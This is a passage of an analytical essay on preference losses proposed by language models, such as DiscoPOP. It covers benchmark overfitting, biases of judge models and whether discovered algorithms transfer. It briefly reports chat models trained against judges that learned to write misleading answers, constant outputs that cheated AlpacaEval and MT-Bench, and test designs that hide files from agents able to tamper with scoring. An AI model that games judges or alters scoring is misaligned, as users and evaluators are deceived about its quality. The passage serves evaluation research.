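To check for overfitting to MT-Bench, Lu and colleagues tested the seven best losses on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has more than 800 single-turn instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers, one from the trained model and the other from either GPT-4 or the base model. The *length-controlled* win rate adjusts for differences in answer length.

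The table uses the abbreviations of GPT-4's names for its losses. The last row is calculated from the seven above it.

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Same, length-controlled (%) | Against base model, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained for the study | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 63.34 |
| DPO, public model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | 59.88 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 54.40 |
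| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 60.94 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 64.14 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 64.41 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 57.48 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 65.18 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 10.67 | 56.14 |
| Average of the seven discoveries | 7.935 | 11.59 | 13.31 | 60.38 |

Of the seven discovered losses, DBAQL scored highest on MT-Bench but did worse than both DPO models on every AlpacaEval measure in the table. DiscoPOP came sixth on MT-Bench. It beat the study's own DPO model by 0.028, less than the 0.078 difference between the two DPO models. The best and worst of the seven losses also differed by 0.078, so MT-Bench gave very little reason to prefer one over another.

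The rank correlation between MT-Bench and the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, calculated from the table, is 0.14 across the seven discoveries. With so few points, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.8. All seven were also chosen for their high MT-Bench scores, and restricting a sample to high scores weakens a correlation. If the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7 over 100 candidates with normally distributed scores, the expected correlation among the top seven on one benchmark would be only about 0.36. So the low figure doesn't show that MT-Bench is useless for selection. It may be good at rejecting a loss that scores 6.4 even if it can't rank those that score 7.9.

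The averages are more informative. Nobody had used AlpacaEval to choose the seven losses, so their average AlpacaEval score is a fair estimate of what selecting on MT-Bench gained. On MT-Bench, the seven averaged 0.047 above the study's own DPO model. On AlpacaEval, their length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 averaged 13.31%, between the two DPO models' 12.81% and 14.73%. Their averages on the other two AlpacaEval measures in the table also fell between those of the two DPO models. On a fourth measure, the win rate against the base model without length control, they averaged 75.4%, below both DPO models (78.72% and 75.75%). The selected losses' small advantage on MT-Bench therefore did not clearly carry over to AlpacaEval.

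PADLL, AQFL and DiscoPOP beat the study's own DPO model on every AlpacaEval measure. AQL beat it on one measure, and the other three losses did not beat it on any. Sakana AI, where two of the researchers worked on the project, wrote that the results generally held up, which is true of the first three losses.

### How much do two DPO models differ?

The public DPO model is a useful second baseline because, according to the description of Sakana AI's released model, *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, the two were trained identically except for the loss. DiscoPOP's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 is only 0.05 percentage points higher than the public DPO model's, but 1.97 points higher than that of the study's own DPO model.

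DiscoPOP's strongest result is its length-controlled win rate against the base model, the only AlpacaEval measure on which it beat every other loss. Lu and colleagues chart this measure on the paper's second page but leave out DBAQL, CELL, PFL and the public DPO model. DiscoPOP leads the study's own DPO model on this measure by 1.84 points, or about four standard errors if the two scores' errors are independent. The study's DPO model and the public one differ by 3.46 points, or nearly seven standard errors by the same calculation.

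The standard errors come from AlpacaEval's own software, which estimates the uncertainty from the choice of questions. They leave out differences between training runs and any small differences in set-up, so two models trained with the same loss can differ by seven standard errors. Lu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for the preference losses, so the paper doesn't show how much of DiscoPOP's lead would remain after retraining.

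AlpacaEval probably scored the same trained models as MT-Bench. If so, no AlpacaEval result could settle this, because a lucky training run would raise a loss's score on both tests.

DBAQL's code is another reason to suspect chance. It calculates a "moving quantile", which gave the loss part of its name, but never uses it. The loss is therefore just a blend of a logistic and an exponential loss, with weights that depend on how much $\rho$ varies within a batch. Once the two pairs in a batch differ by about 3 in $\rho$, the logistic part gets 99% of the weight, and the loss is almost exactly DPO with $\beta$ at 0.056 instead of 0.05. So DBAQL's high MT-Bench score and low AlpacaEval scores must come mostly from batches where $\rho$ varied little, such as those early in training, or from luck.

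### Choosing DiscoPOP with the held-out tests

Lu and colleagues describe AlpacaEval and two other tasks as held-out evaluations, and none of them influenced the search. But the researchers named LRML "DiscoPOP" because it did consistently well on these tasks, and Sakana AI gives the same reason. This was a second round of selection, with seven candidates instead of 100, so the same tests can't also give an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is.

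The size of the bias can be roughly estimated from the 1.92-point gap between the two DPO models. If that gap is typical of chance variation, the length-controlled scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the best of seven equally good losses would average about 1.8 points above the group's mean. DiscoPOP is 1.5 points above the mean, and the top loss, AQFL, is 2.2 above. One pair of models is a very weak basis for estimating noise, but leads of this size could plausibly arise by chance.

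PADLL beat DiscoPOP on MT-Bench and on six of the eight win rates reported for AlpacaEval and the summarization task. Lu and colleagues say they chose DiscoPOP for its unconventional properties as well as its performance, which should reduce the bias somewhat. PADLL is much plainer. It is DPO with a constant factor of 0.9 and half as much weight on pairs where $\rho$ is negative, meaning training has so far favoured the rejected answer.

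### Summaries and film reviews

Lu and colleagues trained new models for the other two tasks, so these tasks are a better test of the losses themselves. For the first, they trained the base model on about 8,000 preference pairs of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries of 694 posts with summaries that people had preferred, and with the base model's.

| Loss | Win rate against human-preferred summaries (%) | Same, length-controlled (%) | Win rate against base model (%) | Same, length-controlled (%) |
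|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 88.27 | 82.82 | 54.38 | 54.64 |
| DiscoPOP | 87.63 | 81.88 | 53.46 | 55.10 |
| PADLL | 88.54 | 76.13 | 55.34 | 55.64 |
| AQFL | 85.03 | 76.23 | 49.56 | 50.38 |
| DBAQL | 84.71 | 78.68 | 52.55 | 55.14 |

On summaries, DiscoPOP was slightly behind DPO on three measures and slightly ahead on one, so its advantage on AlpacaEval didn't carry over. AQFL, which had the best length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, did worse than DPO on all four measures.

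The summaries also give some evidence that the losses really differ in quality. Across all seven discovered losses, the win rate against human-preferred summaries has a rank correlation of 0.64 with AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, even though the two tasks used separate training runs and different data. Its rank correlation with MT-Bench scores is zero. Seven points are too few to establish either figure, but one would expect this pattern if some losses were better than others and their MT-Bench scores were too close together to show which.

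GPT-4 models graded both of these tests as well as MT-Bench, so a preference shared by the judges could produce the same pattern. If a loss gained points on MT-Bench by training models to write in a style those judges score highly, it could keep much of that gain on the other two tests.

The film-review task avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a much smaller model, to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. They repeated the training for nine values of $\beta$ and measured how far each model had drifted from its starting point. At $\beta$ of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP achieved a higher reward than DPO with less drift. At 0.5 and 1.0, its reward was still generally higher. This is the best evidence in the paper that DiscoPOP's advantage is not limited to tests judged by GPT-4, although it comes from a small model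 on a narrow task and some of the differences are small. The researchers had also corrected the generated code before this test.

### A loss that first pushes the wrong way

DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one. Writing $x$ for $\beta\rho$, the loss is

$$f(x) = \left(1-\sigma(x/\tau)\right)\log(1+e^{-x}) + \sigma(x/\tau)\,e^{-x}, \qquad \tau = 0.05,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1. When $x$ is well below zero, the logistic loss gets nearly all the weight, and when $x$ is well above zero, the exponential loss does.

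Training starts at $x = 0$, where the logistic loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the exponential loss is 1. Both fall as $x$ rises, which lowers the blend. But a rise in $x$ also shifts weight from the smaller loss to the larger one, and because $\tau$ is small, this happens quickly. The slope at the start is

$$f'(0) = \frac{1}{4\tau}(1-\log 2) - \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 1.53 - 0.75 = 0.78.$$

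DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5. Training lowers the loss, so DPO immediately makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while DiscoPOP at first makes it less likely.

Lu and colleagues describe the gradient at the start as negative, which conflicts with this result. The paper also gives three versions of the formula, two with sign errors. The generated code matches the version above, which has a positive slope.

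The loss has a local minimum of 0.786 at $x \approx -0.12$ and a local maximum of 0.878 at $x \approx 0.07$, beyond which it falls towards zero. A pair that starts at $x = 0$ lies between the two, so the loss by itself would push it to the minimum, where the rejected answer is slightly favoured.

On the film reviews, 92% of training pairs still ended up beyond the hump, while 6% ended below the valley and 1.35% in between. This may be because $\rho$ adds up changes over every word of an answer, so a single update can carry a pair past a narrow hump, especially when updates for other pairs also move that pair. The wrong-way push may still do harm. Of the four losses whose training curves the paper shows, DiscoPOP had the worst accuracy on preference pairs set aside for evaluation, yet it scored well on MT-Bench.

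Lu and colleagues suggest that the valley could help by catching pairs with unreliable labels. They report that for pairs between the valley and the hump, the two answers' sentiment scores differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 for all pairs. The paper's averages for the pairs on either side of this region are consistent with the overall average only if the two are switched. After this correction, the pairs below the valley differ by 1.14 and those beyond the hump by 4.09. But pairs with similar answers are hard to learn under almost any loss, so they would probably end up with a low or negative $\rho$ anyway. Showing that the valley helps would require a comparison with DPO on the same pairs.

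### What happens when $\beta$ changes

The hump is at a fixed value of $x$, so its position in $\rho$ changes with $\beta$. The positions and slopes in the table are calculated from the formula.

| $\beta$ | Valley at $\rho$ | Hump at $\rho$ | Starting slope in $\rho$ | Film-review training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | 0.008 | stuck writing mostly negative reviews |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | 0.039 | converged |
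| 1.0 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.78 | converged |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 1.96 | collapsed |

The odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one must rise about fourfold at $\beta = 0.05$, and about 1,300-fold at 0.01, before the loss starts to favour the chosen answer. This fits Lu and colleagues' guess that training at 0.01 got stuck in the valley. The model trained at 0.01 was supposed to write positive reviews but mostly wrote negative ones. It earned a reward of about 0.15, compared with 0.86 or more in the runs that converged.

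At $\beta = 2.5$ and 5, the loss spiked and the model then produced invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues suspect that the steep slope near the hump caused this, and suggest limiting the size of each gradient. Numerical overflow could also be responsible. When $x$ falls below about −89, $e^{-x}$ becomes infinite in the usual number formats while its weight rounds to zero, and multiplying the two gives an undefined result. This happens once $\rho$ falls to about −35 at $\beta = 2.5$, but $\rho$ would have to fall to almost −1,800 at $\beta = 0.05$.

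Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to the search having used only $\beta = 0.05$, and the code supports this. DPO multiplies $\rho$ by $\beta$ before doing anything else, but GPT-4's version of DiscoPOP used $\rho$ without $\beta$ to set the blend. This gives exactly the formula above at $\beta = 0.05$, but a loss with a different shape at other values. For example, if $\beta$ is above about 0.10, the generated code's starting slope is negative, as in DPO.

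Five of the seven discoveries had a problem of this kind, and PFL's code left out $\beta$. Lu and colleagues rewrote the losses before the film-review experiment so that $\beta$ would scale $\rho$ as it does in DPO. DiscoPOP's failures at extreme values therefore occurred with the corrected version.

A search at a single value of $\beta$ can't detect this mistake, because code that ignores $\beta$ and code that handles it properly give the same scores at that setting. More MT-Bench questions or repeated training at $\beta = 0.05$ wouldn't have exposed it either, but training a few of the best candidates at a second value might have.

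### Other tests of the method

The same paper includes a small search that worked better. GPT-4 proposed losses for classifying CIFAR-10 images, and each was tested by training a small network for five passes through the data. Lu and colleagues report that the three best losses also worked with other network designs and in training runs of 100 passes. The search did worse when GPT-4 didn't see the scores. So losses found this way can transfer to other learners, at least when the score is accuracy on a large set of labelled images and the data stay the same.

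*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches for a preference loss on simulated bodies in MuJoCo and only then uses the result to train language models. The paper contrasts this method with DiscoPOP's, which optimized the loss directly on the final task. A loss selected in simulation can't have adapted to the quirks of a chat benchmark during the search, though it may have adapted to the simulated tasks instead.

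It is unclear whether anyone outside the original team has replicated DiscoPOP's lead over DPO. Later comparisons don't always include DiscoPOP. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), for example, compares its own loss only with DPO and two newer methods, SimPO and AlphaDPO, on AlpacaEval 2.0. The paper also ranks settings from a grid search by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, the measure it uses for its main comparison, so losses designed by people can also benefit from being selected on the measure used to judge them.

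## What can a training loss gain by pleasing the judge model?

In the search by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4 graded the models, so a loss could also score well by training models to give answers that GPT-4 overrates. A one-line loss is too short to store answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, but it can change a model's general traits, such as the length and formatting of its answers, how confident they sound, and how far the model drifts from the reference model. If a judge overvalues one of these traits, losses that produce more of it get a scorer-specific gain.

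### From a loss to a higher grade

Length is the best-studied case, and the preference for it starts in the training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) examined two public sets of preference pairs, one of dialogues and one of summaries. The chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or parts of words) in the dialogues and 37.9 in the summaries, while the rejected ones averaged 75.7 and 35.2. The chosen answers were only 5% to 8% longer, but models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

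DPO can amplify a small difference because it sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a chosen answer of 300 tokens adds 3 to $\rho$, while one of 100 tokens adds 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) argues from DPO's gradient that training encourages wordiness whenever the chosen answers are systematically longer.

The loss affects how much longer the answers become. Park and colleagues found that models trained with a smaller $\beta$ wrote longer answers, as one would expect if $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. They also replaced $\beta\rho$ in DPO with

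$$\beta\rho + \alpha\left(|y_w| - |y_l|\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts training with a margin of 1 instead of 0. The slope of the logistic loss for that pair is then 0.27, compared with 0.5 under plain DPO and 0.73 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter. Models trained this way wrote answers much closer in length to those of the starting model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different correction cut answer length by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

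A candidate loss in Lu and colleagues' search receives only log-probabilities, so it can't count tokens. It can still behave like DPO with a smaller $\beta$, or weight some preference pairs more heavily than others, and either could change the length of the answers.

Longer answers can get higher grades from a judge model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models with instructions to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and its standard answers were the baseline. Against that baseline, GPT-4 Turbo itself won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Some of the detailed answers may have been better, but a one-sentence instruction can't have made the model that much more capable.

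DPO's gains on AlpacaEval come partly from longer responses. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured the gains on the ordinary benchmark and on a length-matched version. With lengths matched, the gain fell from 4.73 to 3.20 percentage points (about a third) for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 8.33 to 6.96 (about a sixth) for one with 70 billion.

The best losses scored less than a tenth of a point apart on MT-Bench, so even a small difference in the length of the trained models' answers could have changed the ranking.

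### What length control corrects

Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the probability of a win on instruction $x$ modelled as

$$\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)} + \psi\gamma_x\right).$$

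Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is how much longer its answer is, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The fit estimates $\phi$, the effect of length on this model's verdicts, and $\psi$, the effect of difficulty. Setting $\Delta$ to zero and averaging over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose $\theta = -0.5$, $\phi = 0.8$ and the difficulty term is zero. The model's predicted chance of winning is then 53% when its answer is one standard deviation longer and 38% when the lengths are equal.

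The correction removes most of the effect of the verbosity instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, rises from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement is weaker ($p = 0.07$).

Length-controlled win rates still depend partly on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it asked the model for. That range is wider than the gap between DiscoPOP and either DPO model on the same measure.

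The estimate is also less reliable for a loss that lengthens every answer. The regression estimates $\phi$ separately for each model, from instructions on which that model's answers were longer or shorter than the baseline's. If nearly all its answers are longer, the estimate at equal length is an extrapolation.

The standard formula has no term for other features a judge might reward, such as lists, although Dubois and colleagues note that researchers could add such terms. MT-Bench, which was used to select the losses, doesn't control for length.

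### Position, family and style

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured two other biases. Judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers written by models from the same families. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts in total.

The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Judges choosing at random would do so only half the time, so these judges were partly following the order. Averaging the two verdicts cancels this bias but turns each reversal into a tie, so position bias mostly hides real differences between losses instead of favouring one. MT-Bench avoids this bias by grading one answer at a time.

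Family bias is harder to measure. The Qwen judge seemed strongly biased towards Qwen's answers, but those answers were also the best. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Each family got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Familiarity may explain much of this, because the judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token, and accounting for that reduced the family effect by 61%.

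In a loss search, every candidate starts from the same base model, so this preference should mostly cancel out. It could still matter if models from the judge's family wrote the chosen answers in the training data, because a loss that pulled the trained model harder towards those answers would make the model's writing more familiar to the judge. The experiment didn't test that. Family bias is often smaller than the differences between models. When Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, all three ranked five models in the same order.

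Style may affect a judge's overall score more than correctness does. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked judges to rate answers on five criteria as well as overall. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The same judge gave all the ratings, so a single impression could have influenced both the style rating and the overall score.

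Their second experiment avoids this problem because they edited the answers. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Compression may have removed useful content too, but the small penalty for false statements is hard to justify.

Feuer and colleagues also measured how DPO changed scores on tests with known answers. The table shows the scores before and after DPO for models first fine-tuned on three different datasets.

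| First dataset | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose in every row while world knowledge fell. Safety improved, clearly with Magpie, and the changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. A search that selected on the judge's score would have chosen the DPO model every time, and the score would not have shown the drop in world knowledge.

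The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that judge preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. But in the paper's comparison of eight leading models, scores on Arena-Hard, the study's judge-based benchmark, had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40 with two broad benchmarks that don't rely on judge preferences. Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations well.

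### High scores for a constant answer

The most extreme failure comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested programs that ignored the question and always returned the same uninformative text. The researchers optimized the text against GPT-4 without using the benchmarks' questions. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified model at the time had 57.5%, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench. Length control raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% because the text was short.

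These judges were therefore badly misspecified for some inputs, but such inputs are rare. Constant answers that relied only on self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. A loss that trains on ordinary preference pairs is very unlikely to produce the optimized text by accident. The result is therefore better evidence of how wrong a judge can be than of how discovered losses win.

### Do newer judges resist this?

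Many newer judges reason at length before giving a grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this makes them safer to train against. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to imitate its grades. They then used reinforcement learning to train chat models on the smaller judges' grades, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

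With judges that didn't reason, the chat models' scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. With reasoning judges, both scores rose. But Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had learned to write misleading ones that didn't do what the user asked. These answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred a small Llama model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

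A second judge's approval was therefore no protection. The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company, so the three were not very independent. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to its effect in training. After fine-tuning, reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on a fixed test set, but training with them had very different results.

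A search for preference losses optimizes against the judge much less than training directly on its grades does. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a full training run could use more than a million grades, and each one directly affected the model's parameters. A search over 100 losses uses only 100 average scores, and the models never train on the grades. The risk of overfitting to the judge would be greater in a search for reinforcement-learning losses where the judge also supplies the reward.

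### When two judges share their errors

In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 models proposed the losses, graded the trained models for selection and graded most of the held-out tests. The proposer's relation to the judges probably matters least, because a judge receives only the trained model's answers, not the loss's code. The relation between the selection judge and the held-out judge matters more.

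Suppose two judges each pick the better of two answers 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of pairs, and they are wrong 1.2% of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 6% of pairs, and they are wrong 6.6% of the time when they agree. The second judge then adds some evidence, but much less than an independent one would.

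The figure of 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs with known preferred answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ of $n$ judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

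$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

For these three, the result is 1.4.

Other groups of judges lose a similar share of their independence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people per question. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more similar. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, estimates that its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

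A second GPT-4 judge is weak confirmation, and a judge from another company may not be much better. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, but Kohli found a gap of only about 0.05 on one task and 0.11 on another. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among three Gemini models (0.40) as among leading judges from different companies (0.42).

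Shared bias can also inflate the result of a held-out test. In the earlier example of a search over 100 candidates, the winner's lead included 0.034 of true value and an equal scorer-specific gain. If a second scorer's specific gains have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the second scorer would show an average lead of 0.051 after retraining, which overstates the true gain by half. This correlation is between biases towards particular losses, so the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured can't simply be substituted for it. Errors unrelated to the loss average out over hundreds of questions, but a shared bias towards long answers doesn't.

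### How to show that a loss won this way

Judge bias is well measured, but there is very little direct evidence that a discovered loss has won because of it. The best evidence comes from Lu and colleagues' summarization test, where controlling for length lowered the win rate of the discovered loss PADLL by 12 points, but DPO's by only 5. PADLL's summaries probably gained more from their length. But the search didn't use that test to select PADLL, so the result can't show why PADLL did well in the search.

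A direct test would keep every candidate loss from the search and train several new models with each. The original judge would grade the new models' answers twice, first as written and then with lengths matched across losses. Researchers could match lengths by sampling several answers per question and picking those closest to a common length. Other judge models, with errors known to be only weakly related to the original judge's, would grade the same answers, as would people who don't know which loss produced them.

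If the winning loss's lead disappeared when the original judge graded the new models, the lead was noise. If the lead survived with that judge but disappeared both when answers of equal length were compared and when people did the grading, the loss had won by making answers longer. If it survived the equal-length comparison but disappeared when people graded, that would suggest some other bias, such as one toward style. Including losses that scored lower would show whether the judge overrates losses in proportion to how much they lengthen answers. A few winners with nearly equal scores aren't enough to test this.

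Human ratings would be the main cost. Detecting a true win rate of 52% with 80% probability would take about 4,900 comparisons per loss. A hundred comparisons per loss would be far too few to rank the losses, but pooled across 100 losses, they might be enough to show whether the judge favours longer answers more than people do.

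## Do algorithms found by language models transfer to unseen tasks?

Changing the judge shows whether a gain depends on the original judge. Researchers can also change the task, using the code that won the search to train a new policy or model on a problem that the search didn't use. The tasks used to develop an algorithm are its *meta-train* tasks, and the unseen tasks used to evaluate it are its *meta-test* tasks. A new task has new score noise and removes any scorer-specific gain that was limited to the old tasks.

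The results so far are mixed. In the broadest comparison, algorithms written by language models did worse relative to standard human ones when the task changed. A smaller search found one algorithm that did about as well on new tasks and one that did worse.

### How DiscoGen hides the test

*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) introduced DiscoGen, a program that generates problems for algorithm discovery agents. These agents are language models that can read and edit files, run experiments and decide when to submit their work. Each problem specifies which parts of a training program the agent may rewrite, such as the loss, the optimiser or the network, so DiscoGen covers more than the design of objectives.

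In one example from the paper, an agent must write a loss and a network for reinforcement learning, starting from two files that contain only a description of their inputs and outputs. It can run experiments on Ant, a simulated four-legged body, and Freeway, a simplified Atari game where the player crosses a busy road. After the agent submits, DiscoGen uses the same two files to train new policies on Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object, and Craftax, a survival game. A loss that only suits Ant's joints or Freeway's traffic should do badly on these tasks. The paper uses this example to illustrate the format and gives no scores for it.

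DiscoGen doesn't create the code for Pusher and Craftax until the search has ended, because the agent has command-line access and could otherwise read the test files and adapt its algorithm to them. DiscoGen also rebuilds everything except the files the agent was allowed to edit, so an agent that had changed the scoring script would gain nothing from it in the final test.

Many older benchmarks don't have this separation. They may test a trained model on new images, but those images come from the same dataset the agent used to develop its algorithm, so the test can fail to show that the algorithm only suits that dataset.

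DiscoGen can generate about 99 billion problems, but far fewer independent tests, because many problems reuse the same environments. For example, its on-policy reinforcement-learning section has 13 environments, which can be divided into meta-train, meta-test and unused in 1,577,940 ways.

### What happened on the unseen tasks

Goldie and colleagues also made a fixed set of problems called DiscoBench, with tasks from all 14 of DiscoGen's research areas. They tested three open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B, in the same agent program. Each model attempted each task three times, with a limit of 24 hours and 80 or 100 actions per attempt.

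Many attempts failed on new tasks because the code didn't run at all. The share of valid submissions was 66% for DeepSeek and 52% for each of the other two models. Goldie and colleagues attribute the failures to syntax errors and, often, to code that assumed the sizes of the meta-train data.

For valid submissions, a raw drop in score would mean little, since returns in two different games have different scales and one game may simply be harder. Recht and colleagues had a similar problem with their new ImageNet images, where most of the drop was shared by all models. Goldie and colleagues therefore compared the algorithms with each other and with a *baseline*, the standard human-written code for each task. They summarised wins and losses on each dataset as Elo ratings, where an algorithm rated $R_1$ should beat one rated $R_2$ with probability

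$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_2-R_1)/400}}.$$

The table shows their results for the smaller set of tasks on which they kept running each model until it had three valid submissions. The last two columns are calculated from the ratings.

| Algorithms from | Meta-train rating | Meta-test rating | Chance of beating baseline, meta-train | Chance of beating baseline, meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 1080 | 1153 | | |
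| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1049 | 998 | 46% | 29% |
| Devstral 2 | 986 | 954 | 37% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 885 | 894 | 25% | 18% |

DeepSeek's algorithms were nearly as good as the baseline on the tasks they were developed on, but lost to it in about 70% of comparisons on unseen tasks. All three models' algorithms did worse against the baseline on unseen tasks. When failed attempts are included, the change is smaller. DeepSeek's chance of beating the baseline fell from 36% to 30% and Devstral's from 26% to 22%, while GPT-OSS's rose from 20% to 23%.

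Goldie and colleagues describe this pattern as "signs of meta-overfitting", but two other explanations could account for part of it. First, they reserved the slowest datasets for the meta-test, so the unseen tasks may be larger as well as new, and the standard algorithms may handle large datasets better. Second, human researchers have used datasets such as CIFAR-100 for years, so the standard algorithms used as the baseline may already suit them. Swapping the meta-train and meta-test datasets and repeating the searches would help to separate these explanations from overfitting. DiscoGen makes this swap easy, but DiscoBench uses one fixed split for each research area.

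Goldie and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that changing the datasets completely changes the ranking of the three models and the baseline. They ranked these four on each task and measured how similar the rankings were between tasks. Their evidence is that clear groups of similar tasks appeared in the meta-train results and largely disappeared in the meta-test results. But each ranking has only four entries, and two random rankings of four have a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, a third of the time. Some of the groups could therefore have appeared and disappeared by chance.

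### Two algorithms that did transfer

Some of the discovered algorithms did well on both meta-train and unseen tasks. Goldie and colleagues report that two transferred especially well, though neither was the best on its meta-train tasks. The algorithms that were best on the meta-train tasks generally didn't transfer well, as one would expect if their lead came partly from luck or from features that helped only on those tasks.

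One of the two is a loss for language models. The agent developed it on general web text and web pages about mathematics, and DiscoGen tested it on computer code and short stories. The loss uses a technique from face recognition that requires the correct answer to win by a margin. It also contains one term that discourages the model from being too certain and another that encourages certainty. Its success shows that a strange-looking loss can work on new data. But Goldie and colleagues picked it for its meta-test results, so those results probably overstate how good it is.

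The other is a network for MinAtar, a set of small Atari-like games. The agent developed it on Breakout and Freeway, and it also did very well on the unseen games Asterix and Space Invaders. Its code reshapes every observation into a 10-by-10 grid with four layers. This worked in the test because all four games take place on small grids. The same code would crash on Ant, which reports positions and speeds instead of a picture. An algorithm can therefore pass a properly hidden test and still depend on something that the test tasks happen to share with the tasks used in the search.

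### Adding another loop

Researchers can also use DiscoGen to improve the agents themselves. Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the prompt for a DeepSeek agent 30 times. After each revision, they showed Claude how well the agent's algorithm had done on its meta-train and meta-test tasks, and told it to raise overall performance. They ran this process four times, spreading 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks over the 30 revisions, and compared the four final prompts on DiscoBench.

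| Tasks used to tune the prompt | Familiar areas: meta-train | Familiar areas: meta-test | New areas: meta-train | New areas: meta-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
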